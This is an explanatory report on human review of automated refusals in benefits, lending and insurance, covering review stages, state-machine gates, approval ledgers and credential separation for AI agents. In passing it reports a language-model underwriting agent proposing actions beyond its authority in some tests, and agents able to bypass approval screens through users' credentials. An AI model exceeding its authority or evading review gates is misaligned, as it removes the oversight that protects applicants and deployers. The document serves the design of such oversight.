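# Human Review of Automated Refusals: Built Into the System or Left as a Setting

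## What an adverse automated decision is, and where a person can enter it

Public agencies, lenders and insurers use software to decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a payment on a claim. Lawyers and regulators call this automated decision-making. Some of these systems only prepare a case for a person to decide, while others decide it without human involvement. The difference matters most to the person affected when the decision is a refusal. Suppliers, which build these systems, and deployers, which use them to decide cases, must therefore choose whether a refusal can take effect before a person has decided it, and who can change that arrangement later.

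### One claim, from form to appeal

In an invented case, Joan Pruitt, a hotel cook whose kitchen has closed, applies to her state for unemployment benefits. According to Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, adjudicators of such claims in the United States look mainly at whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether she left the job through no fault of her own. Pruitt meets both conditions.

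At intake she fills in a web form and uploads photographs of her pay slips. Software turns the images into text and looks for blank fields. One photograph is blurred. A clerk could enter the process here, look at the picture and ring her for a better one. If no clerk does, the software sends her a request with a ten-day deadline, and closes the claim if she misses it.

Suppose she answers in time. In the data matching stage, the software compares the wages she declared with the wages her employer reported. The hotel changed owners in the spring, so half her pay is recorded under the new owner's number, and the software finds only the other half. A caseworker who compared the two figures might well guess why they differ. If no caseworker does, the mismatch passes to the scoring stage, where a statistical model puts the chance that the claim is false at 0.81. A person could also enter before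 scoring and remove a mismatch that has an innocent explanation.

The agency's software then turns the score into an outcome. Routing is the rule that sends a case either to an automatic outcome or to a person. Pruitt's agency pays if the score is below 0.3, sends the case to a caseworker if it is from 0.3 to 0.7, and refuses if it is above 0.7. Pruitt's score is 0.81, so nobody opens her file. The agency could instead have put a review gate at this point, which holds any adverse decision until a person has decided it.

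The software then writes the notice and posts it. An official who read outgoing letters would have the last chance to correct the mistake before it affected Pruitt. After that, she can only appeal. When she does, a hearing officer opens the file, notices the change of owner and orders payment, eight weeks after her wages stopped.

People can enter at six places, but their presence at one does not make up for their absence at another. A clerk who retypes a blurred pay slip has handled the case but has not reviewed the refusal. In *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, the law firm Shoosmiths says that under British data protection law the result is still automated if a human determines only the input data. Averages can also be misleading, since an agency may truthfully report that caseworkers handle most of its claims while everyone above 0.7 gets a machine's answer.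 Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, call this selective automation and list it among the complications of applying data protection law to decisions with several stages.

### What counts as adverse

An adverse decision refuses, cuts, ends or worsens something that a person applied for or already has. Besides outright refusals, this includes an award of half what the rules allow, a benefit that stops in its third month, and a loan or insurance policy offered only at a higher price.

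US credit law shows how much the wording of a definition affects which decisions count as adverse. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes a definition of "adverse action" that includes refusing to lend substantially the amount requested, refusing to raise a limit for someone who applied for more, and closing an account. A lender that closes accounts with low limits but keeps those with higher ones has taken adverse action against the customers it dropped. But a refusal to lend the amount requested doesn't count if the lender offers a smaller loan and the applicant accepts it. The definition also excludes unfavorable changes that affect substantially all accounts of a class, and most actions a lender takes in response to a current default.

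Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, treats partial success more strictly in its *Usage Policy* for customers. A customer's system may grant a public benefit or pay an insurance claim without human review only if the outcome is "wholly favorable" to the individual, which excludes a reduced amount or an approval with conditions. Loans are not on the list of exempt approvals, so a person has to review the decision whether the loan is approved or refused. The stricter rule suits this subject better, since someone who accepts half a benefit because the rent is due has still lost the other half.

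Designers easily overlook two borderline kinds of adverse decision: fraud flags and closures for missing papers. A fraud flag is not formally a decision, but if payment stops while the flag stands, the claimant is as badly off as if the agency had refused her. In a closure for missing papers, the software ends the case because a deadline has passed, even though nobody has judged the claim to be bad. If Pruitt had missed the message about her blurred photograph, she would have received no benefit, and the agency might not have counted her case as a refusal in its statistics.

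### Rules, scores and language-model agents

Automated decision-making is older than artificial intelligence and does not require it. A rule-based system applies conditions that someone wrote down, such as refusing anyone whose reported wages in the past year fall below a set sum. It always gives the same answer for the same facts, and a reviewer can check it by asking whether the facts were right and whether the rule matches the law. Its errors tend to come in batches, because one wrong rule affects everyone it covers.

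A statistical model uses past cases to find which features went with fraud, default or costly claims, then scores a new applicant by how closely she resembles the people in those cases. Pruitt's 0.81 describes claims that look like hers. No single condition failed, so a reviewer has no simple fact to verify and has to weigh the score against the rest of the file. Refusal also depends on a threshold, which someone at the agency set at 0.7. That choice is a policy about people, even if it looks like a technical parameter.

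Language-model agents are the newest of these tools. A language model can read Pruitt's letter from the hotel, compare it with the wage record and draft a decision with reasons. An agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can also update the record and send the notice. The reviewer now receives a draft with a well-written argument, which may be persuasive but wrong. An agent may also take a claim from intake to notice in a single run, with no pause between the proposed decision and its effect unless a designer adds one.

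Many deployers combine all of these. Martin and colleagues rank nine uses of automation in an unemployment claim by their probable influence on the outcome. The least influential are gathering documents into one file and converting images to text. The middle of the ranking includes summaries and translations, checks of draft decisions for errors, the grouping of similar cases, and a chatbot for claimants' questions. The top three, in increasing order of influence, are flagging a claim as suspected fraud, making a preliminary decision that a human adjudicator reviews, and making a fully automatic decision. They argue that safeguards should grow with a tool's autonomy, and that a rule treating all nine alike would delay harmless improvements. Because the uses differ so much, knowing that an agency uses AI is not enough to tell whether anyone reviews its refusals.

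### Review before, review after, and review in name

In prior review, a person examines the case before the decision takes effect. In review on request, the decision takes effect first, and a person examines it afterwards if the affected person asks. The wording of official guidance can confuse the two. Shoosmiths quote the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as advising that human involvement should in most cases come "after the automated decision has taken place". That sounds like review on request, but it could also describe prior review, which happens after the software produces its result and before that result binds the applicant.

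The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, regards that interval as the critical one in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because an operator can still intervene before anyone is harmed. Prior review puts the burden on the deployer, who must pay people to read files and must delay some good decisions. Review on request shifts much of the burden to the applicant, who has to understand the notice, suspect that the decision is wrong, act before a deadline and live without the money meanwhile. Applicants who do not ask get no review. For those who do, Shoosmiths note that British law leaves open whether a human must make the decision afresh or the deployer may run the software again on settings that a human has checked.

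Many deployers also have staff audit a sample of finished cases. These audits can expose a bad rule or a drifting score, and so protect later applicants. They do little for Pruitt, whose refusal has already taken effect and whose file may not be in the sample.

Any of these can become nominal review, in which a person signs but does not examine the case or cannot change the result. The cause can be workload, a manager's displeasure at delays, or automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS advises deployers to presume that a system is in effect deciding alone where staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists working conditions that make it practical for a reviewer to override, or depart from, the system's recommendation: a job description that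 expressly permits it, a cap on cases per shift, and a button that is easy to reach.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more exact test of what a reviewer can change. They borrow it from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They treat the software as a machine that sometimes pauses to ask a human a question. The question is a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of possible outcomes open. The power to halt everything does not count. If there are no real queries, the human can only let the machine proceed or stop it, which they call trivial monitoring. If there is exactly one, at the very end, the human's answer is the output (endpoint action). If there is more than one, the human and machine pass the work back and forth (involved interaction).

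In Pruitt's case, a caseworker whose screen offers "proceed" and "stop" can block the refusal but cannot pay her, so her claim stays undecided. A caseworker who can choose between full payment, part payment and refusal decides the claim. If the software had referred the missing wages to a caseworker earlier, that caseworker might have prevented the 0.81.

### From a written policy to a system that cannot refuse

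If a deployer, supplier or legislature wants a person to decide every refusal, its options for securing this can be ranked from least to most firm.

The loosest way to require human review is through a written policy. Anthropic requires that a qualified person with authority to change the result review a model's recommendation on credit, insurance or public benefits before anyone uses it to implement a decision. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar customers from automating high-stakes actions in the same fields without human review. Either company can cut off a customer who breaks its rule. But neither rule by itself makes the customer's software hold a refusal for review, so a programmer could still set it to mail the model's refusals automatically.

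Configurable settings are in the middle. They are switches, thresholds or rules that the deployer uses to choose when a person reviews a case. Sardine, a vendor of fraud-prevention software, describes a system that combines the deployer's rules with model scores to instantly approve, decline or ask for a further check. An analyst sees a case only if the routing is set to send it to one. A setting can also depend on results. The ICO's *Human review* guidance includes the option of returning to manual review when automatic processing falls below the level that the organisation has set as tolerable.

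The strict approach is an architectural constraint, a review step that the deployer cannot switch off without rebuilding the system. *Mandatory Review Workflow*, an undated technical guide to compliance with the EU's AI Act, describes a system in which no model output can take effect without passing through the reviewer's screen, and no configuration flag, administrator override or other program can bypass that step. A designer can go further and give the software no way to refuse a case, so that it can only approve the case or refer it to a person.

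Neighbouring points on this scale may look identical on an ordinary day. If Pruitt's agency moved its upper threshold from 0.7 to 1.0, every doubtful claim would go to a caseworker, just as it would under a constraint. But if the backlog doubled, a manager could move the threshold back in a minute, whereas a constraint would force the agency to hire, wait or commission new software. Constraints have gaps too. If a supplier locks the outcome named "refuse" but not "close for missing papers", the system can still close a claim without review. Nor can a software lock ensure that the reviewer reads the file.

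### Whether to review, and what guarantees it

People debating these systems often treat two questions as one: which refusals, if any, a person should review, and whether a promise, a setting, or the construction of the system should guarantee that review. The answers can vary independently. A benefits director may firmly believe that a person should review refusals before they take effect, but still want that review to be a setting because she expects emergencies in which she would rather pay staff to clear urgent claims. Another director may think that most small refusals need no reviewer, yet want review of terminations built into the system so that his successors can't turn it off.

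The two questions also call for different evidence. A low catch rate, meaning that reviewers correct only a small share of the wrong refusals they see, makes review less useful, however firmly the system enforces it. If managers tend to switch review off when queues grow, that is a reason to prevent them from doing so, but only where the review was useful.

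## How mandatory review and optional review are built in software

Programmers often describe a claims system as a set of states, with rules for moving a claim between them. Joan Pruitt's claim for unemployment benefits, which the software scored at 0.81, needs five states: submitted, scored, approved, referred (waiting for a caseworker) and refused. A review gate restricts the moves that end in "refused", and a programmer can write that restriction as a setting or as a constraint.

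### One claims system, built twice

In the configurable build, the agency gets a flag that turns review of refusals on or off, and thresholds for the score.

```
settings (an administrator can edit these):
    review_refusals = on
    approve_below   = 0.3
    refuse_above    = 0.7

after scoring a claim:
    if score < approve_below:
        state = approved
    else if score > refuse_above and review_refusals is off:
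        state = refused
    else:
        state = referred
```

While the flag is on, Pruitt's claim goes to a caseworker. If an administrator turns the flag off, the same code refuses her claim immediately. The administrator could then prevent that refusal by raising the refusal threshold to 0.9, so that the code automatically refuses only claims with higher scores than hers.

The constrained build has a list of permitted moves, and every change of state has to pass through one function that checks the list.

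```
permitted moves:
    submitted -> scored      software
    scored    -> approved    software
    scored    -> referred    software
    referred  -> approved    caseworker
    referred  -> refused     caseworker

after scoring a claim:
    if score < approve_below:  move(claim, approved)
    else:                      move(claim, referred)

move(claim, new_state):
    if the list has no such move for this actor:
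        stop, and log the attempt
    else:
        claim.state = new_state
```

No line leads from "scored" to "refused", so no setting can produce an automatic refusal. An administrator who wants one needs a programmer to add that line and release a new version.

The approval threshold is still a setting, and it affects how many people are refused. EviCore, which reviews requests for medical treatment for American health insurers, uses an algorithm that can approve a request but cannot deny one. In 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported, from interviews with former employees, that the company could still raise or lower denials by adjusting the algorithm. It estimates each request's chance of approval. Sending everything below 95% to reviewers leads to more denials than sending everything below 75%, because reviewers turn down some of what they see. Cigna, which owns EviCore, said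 that the company used algorithms only to speed up approvals, and both accounts could be true. The US Federal Housing Administration's mortgage scorecard has the same structure, since it either accepts a loan or refers it to an underwriter. A deployer might defend its choice of threshold with audits of past approvals.

### What the caseworker's answer can change

The list of permitted moves shows who makes the final move, but not how much that person can influence the result. The classification by Chiodo and colleagues describes this influence by treating the software as an oracle machine and the caseworker as the oracle it consults. Trivial monitoring is a total function, which gives the same result whoever the caseworker is, unless that person halts it. An endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the software consults the caseworker once, at the end, and returns the answer. Involved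 interaction is a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions with computation in between.

The constrained build gives the caseworker an endpoint action, since she either approves or refuses and her choice ends the case. If her screen had only the buttons "confirm refusal" and "leave in queue", her role would be reduced to trivial monitoring. The constraint would still be met, because every refusal would still start from "referred" and carry a caseworker's name.

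One more permitted move would give her a larger role:

```
    referred  -> scored      caseworker, with corrected facts
```

A caseworker who notices that the hotel changed owners can now merge the two employer numbers, which removes the mismatch, and send the claim back for a new score. If the score drops below 0.3, the software pays Pruitt.

Chiodo and colleagues connect each arrangement with typical failures. In trivial monitoring, the passive role encourages automation bias and fatigue, and the person may lack the courage to halt the process. An endpoint action depends on a single judgment, so a confusing screen or too little time can ruin it. Involved interaction gives the person the most power, but it makes it harder to tell afterwards whose input caused a mistake, and it can blur roles and tire people out. They recommend more than trivial monitoring where possible, and warn against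 "bolting-on" a human to an existing workflow. Their case is mostly theoretical, since they drew the list of failures from consultations with start-ups and earlier literature and did not measure error rates. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell which arrangement a real system has, because the software might ignore or even invert the reviewer's answers.

### Six ways to enforce the gate

A list of permitted moves is only as strong as the mechanism that enforces it. The table orders these mechanisms from weakest to strongest.

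| Means of enforcement | Who can undo it | What trace that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | Anyone who can edit the prompt; the model can also fail to follow it | An older version of the prompt, if the deployer keeps one |
| Flag | An administrator | An entry in the settings log, if the system has one |
| Output format with no refusal value | A programmer who changes the format or the code that reads it | A new software release |
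| Database rule requiring a named reviewer | A database administrator; any program that can fill in a name | A change to the database's rules, or an implausible pattern of reviews |
| Credentials that only staff hold | Whoever grants access rights; a caseworker who lends out a login | A new entry in the access records, or one login working at impossible speed |
| Separate notice service that rejects unsigned refusals | Whoever runs the service or issues the signing keys | A change in a second system's records |

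**Instruction in a prompt.** Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested how well a language model follows a prompt that forbids binding decisions. Their agent reads an application for business insurance and recommends whether to insure the applicant. In 25 tests, it suggested actions beyond its authority 7 times. When a second agent criticised each draft first, this happened in none of the 25. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since an agent that overstepped 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 25 tests without a violation.

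Roy and Singh build human review into the software as well as the prompt. A human has to authorise each decision before the system records it, and the agent's output format has no field for carrying out a binding action. The format allows "Decline" as a recommendation, alongside "Bind" and "Refer", so the underwriter may open a file that already contains an argument for refusal. In a test on 500 curated cases, the critic raised the agent's agreement with expert decisions from 92% to 96%. Roy and Singh did not run the agent on an insurer's live applications or report how often underwriters corrected a wrong "Decline".

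The flag that turns human review on or off can be a word in a policy file. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives an example in which releasing a new detection model has the effect "Approve" instead of the ordinary "Allow", and the file names the role that must approve the release. Someone with permission to edit the file could remove the human approval step by changing that word. Some products offer this choice openly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes five permission levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ranging from asking the user about everything dangerous to having no gates.

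A model whose output format allows only "approve" and "refer" cannot propose a refusal. Software can enforce the format while the model is writing by blocking any continuation that would break it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), two language models judged whether to permit each of 160 requests. With looser formats, the smaller model gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of them, and the larger one on 48 to 50. Each failure blocked the request, so it looked like a denial in the totals. With an enforced format, both models returned a usable decision every time, though not necessarily a correct one.

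A claims system therefore needs a rule that sends unreadable answers to a caseworker. The format restricts only the model, so another program could still close every claim that has been marked "refer" for more than a month.

**Database rule.** The database can reject any record of a refusal that lacks a review:

```
accept state = refused only if:
    the reviewer is a current caseworker
    the review covers this version of the file
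    the review is later than the score
```

This applies to every program that writes to the database, including a script written in a hurry to clear a backlog. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) recommends that an approval record contain the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version of the document, the time, and a hash, a short code computed from the document that changes if the document is altered. It also forbids treating approval of one thing as approval of another, unless a policy explicitly allows it. A caseworker who confirmed that Pruitt's photographs were legible would not have approved her refusal by doing so. But a program that can write to the reviewer field can enter a caseworker's name there even if the caseworker never reviewed the case.

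**Staff credentials.** The agency can prevent that by letting only caseworkers' accounts record a refusal. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design for AI agents. The agent prepares an irreversible action, but only a separate program, the commit adapter, holds the credential needed to carry it out. The adapter checks for an approval in a ledger that programs can add to but not rewrite. It blocks the action unless the approval matches the document, the policy version and the path the case took through the workflow. Without this separation, an approval screen may be easy to bypass, because many programming agents have access to the user's own credentials.

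Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the component that checks whether every path to an action has the right gate. They gave it 999 synthetic workflows, including some with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a gate on only some branches, and it classified all of them correctly. They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not test the separation that makes the check binding, including whether the credential stays out of the agent's reach and whether an attacker could bypass the adapter. They also did not test how the design performs in live use.

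The last check can be placed outside the claims system, in a separate service that sends the letters. This service sends a refusal only if a caseworker has digitally signed that exact decision. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a similar gate for AI agents. The gate compares a signed approval with the outgoing request and marks the approval as used before letting the request through. Limiting each approval to one use would stop a program from sending last year's signed refusal in answer to a new claim.

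A check at the moment of sending can also catch approvals that have gone out of date. Suppose a caseworker signs Pruitt's refusal on Monday, and the hotel's letter about the change of owner arrives on Tuesday, before Wednesday's post. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, studied the same problem in bank payments. They constructed 144 histories in which authority, evidence or available funds might change between assessment and payment. A version that relied on the earlier state released 23 payments it should have held, while two versions that checked again at the end released none wrongly.

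The notice service controls only the letter. If other software stops the payments, Pruitt could lose her money without getting a letter, so the agency has to require the same signature in that software too.

### Where a gate fails in ordinary use

Even without an attacker, a gate that works exactly as designed can leave people without a benefit that nobody decided to refuse.

A real claims system has more than five states and can record a refusal as closed, withdrawn, duplicate, or approved for $0. A lawsuit against Carelon, another American company that reviews treatment requests, alleged that it set its fax machines to receive only 5 to 10 pages and then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. According to ProPublica, the company denied the allegations and settled for $13 million in 2022.

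A designer can avoid relying on names by defining the gate according to its effect on the person:

```
adverse = the outcome pays less than the person asked for
          or less than the person receives now

if adverse: require a caseworker's signature
```

This covers closures and zero awards whatever the system calls them. It also makes more work for caseworkers, who have to sign off claims that people really did abandon. The path checker in *Guarded Commits* could help find routes that avoid the gate, but only after someone has marked the final action as needing approval.

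**Delay.** *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. In a demonstration with 400,000 synthetic households and a $12 million budget, 272,508 households could not cover their basic needs. The planner found assistance for 109,650 of them. It rejected none of the other 162,858, but they got no plan.

The order of the queue also matters. The system scores each household's need, but its planner ranks possible aid packages by how much need they relieve per dollar. Of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores, 616 got no plan. They were typically more expensive to help, with a median cost of basic needs of $163 a month, compared with $105 for the households in the group that got a plan. Cost rises with household size, but the system's measure of benefit does not count how many people a package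 helps. A household ranked 281st by need got nothing, although 97% of its basic needs were uncovered, while one ranked 221,544th got a plan because its 6% gap was cheap to close.

Nowak reports these results openly and says that reviewers need to know what the queue is ranking. The study trained the model only on synthetic data and did not test human review. The "human in the loop" requirement is a flag in the model's metadata. Requiring review before a rejection does not help a household whose claim nobody reaches before the money runs out. A deployer could address this by treating a place below the cut-off as an adverse decision and reporting how long each claim has spent in "referred" status.

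**Bulk sign-off.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises designers to group related approvals and to consider automating any type of action that users always approve. That is sensible when an agent wants to change five files, but on a claims screen it could lead to a "select all" button, and later to a rule that removes the reviewers because they have stopped disagreeing with the system. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls it "approval fatigue" when users click approve by reflex.

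Insurers' targets can have a similar effect. A former EviCore doctor told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. A separate ProPublica investigation reported that Cigna doctors spent only seconds on each denial. Software can at least require a separate signature for each file and record how long the file was open.

Reusing an earlier decision for a similar case is a less obvious kind of bulk sign-off. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated this on their public traces. In code review, exact matches were so rare that reuse would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. For writing suggestions it would have avoided 72%, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided. They also tested a rule that let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review. Its results differed from the human record in roughly 63%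 of the additional cases it covered. They treat these as stress tests, and a difference is not always an error, but the figures are a reason to be careful with a rule that refuses one claim because a caseworker refused a similar one.

### When the deadline passes and nobody is free

Suppose the agency must decide within 21 days, and on the last day Pruitt's claim is still waiting for a caseworker. The software needs a default, and guidance written for AI agents only partly helps in choosing one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests reminding the person, proceeding with a safe default, or aborting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that systems "fail closed", so that work stays blocked if a step it depends on times out. It also warns that treating a timeout as a success destroys the evidence of failure. A claims system should therefore record every expired deadline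 as a separate event. But "fail closed" could mean blocking either the refusal or the payment, and blocking the payment harms the claimant.

If the system refuses unreviewed cases by default, it will issue automatic refusals whenever the queue is long enough, and a manager can increase their number by cutting staff. The constrained build would prevent this because its list of allowed status changes doesn't let software move a case from "referred" to "refused".

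Holding the claim is compatible with the constraint, and is also the result if nobody programs a default. The delay harms the claimant but doesn't change the agency's refusal figures. Kurz and colleagues note that keeping every request on hold prevents invalid releases but can leave customers without a resolution. They would give each hold a responsible person, a deputy, a permitted next step, and deadlines for review and for updating the customer. If a deadline passes, the case goes to someone else and the payment remains unauthorised. They developed these requirements partly from 15 survey responses and did not test how holds are handled. Their specification mainly concerns bank payments, but it includes an insurance example in which a finding that a policy does not cover a claim leads to referral.

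Approving the claim puts the cost on the deployer, which gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers. It also means paying some false claims, and dishonest applicants might learn to flood the queue. Let p be the share of expired claims that are valid, H the harm of refusing a valid claim, and L the loss from paying an invalid one. Approving everyone does less damage than refusing everyone if

pH > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (L + H).

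If the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment, approval is the better default whenever more than a quarter of the expired claims are valid. The agency would have to audit a sample to estimate that share, because these claims went to a caseworker for looking doubtful and its usual share of valid claims may not apply. L also varies by field. A benefits agency can approve one week's payment at a time, whereas a lender that approves a mortgage by default has committed the whole sum. A demand to repay a provisional payment is itself an adverse decision and needs a review gate.

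New evidence may resolve some cases before the deadline. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a design for AI agents in which a deferred action can resume after a person's decision, a timeout or new information, and the system then evaluates it again. If the system handled Pruitt's claim this way, the hotel's letter could trigger a new score and a payment without waiting for a caseworker. But human approval in this design does not directly authorise the action, so an automatic rule might still block a payment that a caseworker had approved. A claims system could avoid this by letting the second evaluation approve a claim but never reverse a caseworker's approval.

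### How firm an architectural constraint is

Programmers can change an architectural constraint too. Whoever wrote the list of permitted moves can add a move from "scored" to "refused". How architectural a constraint is therefore depends on how many people have to cooperate to remove the gate, how long that takes, and whether anyone outside the group would notice.

A record that reads "human review: yes" may not show whether the review could have stopped the action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes that each approval record should also state how enforceable the approval was. Its strongest class is a gate that can pause an action before it has any effect. In other classes, a different program enforced the decision, the action finished without a hard review gate, or the system only imported evidence afterwards. Only some of these arrangements could have stopped Pruitt's refusal.

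Even an elaborate design can leave human review as a setting. The guarantee in *Guarded Commits* depends on four trusted components, and anyone who controls one of them can defeat it. The adapter checks that an approval exists, but an automatic rule can supply that approval if the governing policy permits it. An agency could install the whole system, write a policy that accepts any score above 0.7 as approval for a refusal, and send out automatic refusals with complete records.

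The same code can also be harder for one deployer to change than for another. An agency that buys its claims system without access to the source code must ask the supplier to add a permitted move. An agency with its own programmers could add it in an afternoon, unless a separate body runs the notice service and holds the list of valid signatures.

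## The case for building review into the system

IBM wrote in a 1979 training manual that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision (quoted in Bonderud, 2025). People who want review built into decision systems have since narrowed that idea to refusals. They accept that software may pay a claim by itself, but they want it to be unable to deny one.

### From the 2022 Blueprint to current statements

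In 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the government now keeps online only as a historical record. It called for systems in sensitive domains such as health and employment to "incorporate human consideration for adverse or high-risk decisions", but accepted that software could deliver positive outcomes directly. For systems that can withhold wages or impose immediate financial penalties, it called for human help to be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. One of its examples was Michigan's fraud detection system, which withheld people's wages without human review. The Blueprint supports prior review more clearly than it supports building review into the system, because it did not call for a review step that deployers cannot switch off.

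A binding federal policy followed in 2024. It required a person to review the results whenever an agency used AI to detect fraud in government services, according to a news report on Nordot. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, replaced it with a memo that sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, agencies must ensure adequate human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and publish any waiver with a justification. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new memo as more flexible and led by the agencies, which makes consistent implementation harder.

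The strictest recent example is Nowak's humanitarian aid system, which bans automatic rejection. He reasons that technology can change work fastest where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must change it slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid. He also wants the final decision to stay with a person who can be asked "why?".

### The argument, premise by premise

A full version of the argument needs five premises:

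1. A wrong refusal can do harm that no later correction undoes, whereas a deployer can often recover a wrong payment.
2. Many people never appeal a wrong refusal, so the deployer never learns of it.
3. A person who examines cases first will correct enough wrong refusals to justify the cost and the delay.
4. Deployers save money by refusing, and will be tempted to drop the review when money or staff run short.
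5. Taking the switch away from them prevents this without doing more harm than it avoids.

The claims about harm, appeals and reviewers support having a person decide first, and the claims about temptation and the switch support making this a constraint rather than a setting.

How much weight to give a missed month's rent against a lost payment is partly a moral question. Most of the other questions are empirical: how often systems refuse wrongly, who appeals, how many mistakes reviewers catch, and what deployers do with an optional review setting when queues grow.

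Even supporters of built-in review are cautious about how many errors reviewers will catch. The White House conceded that people make mistakes and that a human fallback will not always have the right answer. Nowak calls his rule a deliberately weaker claim than "human oversight fixes algorithmic harm", because oversight policies often fail in practice. If reviewers catch few errors, supporters can still argue that review makes someone accountable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses ration shops in India that turned people away under Aadhaar, the national identity system, with no identifiable person effectively responsible for the denial. A named reviewer would fill that gap, but only if the reviewer had considered the case and could explain the decision.

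### Unequal harm

The classic statement of the first premise is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court decision that predates these systems. New York City residents challenged the way officials cut off their welfare payments. Recipients who won a hearing after the cutoff got back all the money wrongly withheld. The Court still required a hearing before it, because stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

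The *Goldberg* judgment also limits the argument for built-in review. The Court distinguished welfare recipients, who become desperate as soon as their aid stops, from a blacklisted government contractor or a taxpayer denied an exemption. Someone refused a second credit card is closer to the taxpayer. *Goldberg* also concerned people already receiving aid, whereas many automated refusals affect new applicants.

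The case also poses a problem for supporters of a review gate, because New York already had people making the decisions. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and a more senior official would review the file on request before payments stopped. The Court found this insufficient because recipients could not appear in person, present evidence orally or question the witnesses against them. A caseworker who reads Joan Pruitt's file and signs her refusal would give her less protection than the procedure the Court rejected.

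An agency can estimate when prior review is worth its cost. Let e be the share of proposed refusals that are wrong, k the catch rate, H the harm that an early correction prevents, in dollars, and c the cost of one review. Leaving aside any new mistakes by reviewers, review is worthwhile if

e × k × H > c.

Suppose a review costs $20, 5% of proposed refusals are wrong, and reviewers correct 30% of those. The agency then spends about $1,333 for each wrong refusal it prevents. That is cheap if the refusal would have made a family lose its home, but hard to justify for a $50 claim.

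### Errors that nobody reports

A deployer can't reliably learn its error rate from appeals if few people appeal, and few do in American health insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Customers appealed roughly 263,000 of them, fewer than 1%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered.

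People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong is probably less than a third. But so many denials were never appealed that even a low error rate matters. If 1% of them were wrong, that would be about 850,000 mistakes, more than eight times the number corrected on appeal. The harm per mistake is harder to estimate, because a quarter of the recorded reasons for denial are administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and some claims counted as denied were later paid under a new filing.

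People have several reasons for not appealing. In a 2023 survey, KFF found that only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The justices in *Goldberg* reasoned that someone looking for the day's food has less time to fight the welfare office. Sheehy describes recipients of social programmes as the people least able to deal with errors in government decisions.

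People are more likely to contest a refusal when more money is at stake. Allsup (2026), a company that represents disability claimants and so profits from appeals, cites official data showing that about six in ten people refused US disability insurance do not file the first appeal. Yet the Center for Retirement Research's *Denied Disability, Yet Unemployed* reports that older applicants very commonly appeal or reapply. The figures may differ partly because reapplying would not count as an appeal. Persistence can matter a good deal. *Outcome Variation in the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* reports that few refusals are reversed at the first appeal, but a substantial share of applicants who go on to a hearing eventually succeed.

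In lending, an appeal may not reveal the error either. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that checks on accepted applicants alone cannot establish that a lender treats two groups equally. One common test compares the share of creditworthy people in each group who get a loan. Among people who have loans, that share is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is always zero, however many creditworthy applicants the lender turned away.

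Lenders try to make up for the missing data with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants. These estimates can also mislead. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated average creditworthiness equals its refusal rate multiplied by the average prediction error among those refused. If a lender refuses 40% of a group and underestimates the refused applicants' chance of repaying by an average of 10 percentage points, its estimate for the whole group will be 4 points too low.

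Prior review helps with hidden errors when the reviewer can find the correct information in the file or by making a phone call, as with Pruitt's missing wages. It helps much less with a loan, because the reviewer, like the model, cannot know whether the applicant would repay. The lender would learn more by lending to a few applicants whom the model would have refused.

### Who gains from a refusal

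Valdrighi and colleagues write the lender's reward as a(y − c), where a is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of approving. A good loan earns 1 − c and a bad one loses c. A refusal earns zero whether it was right or wrong. Managers therefore see their bad loans in the accounts, but not the applicants they refused who would have repaid.

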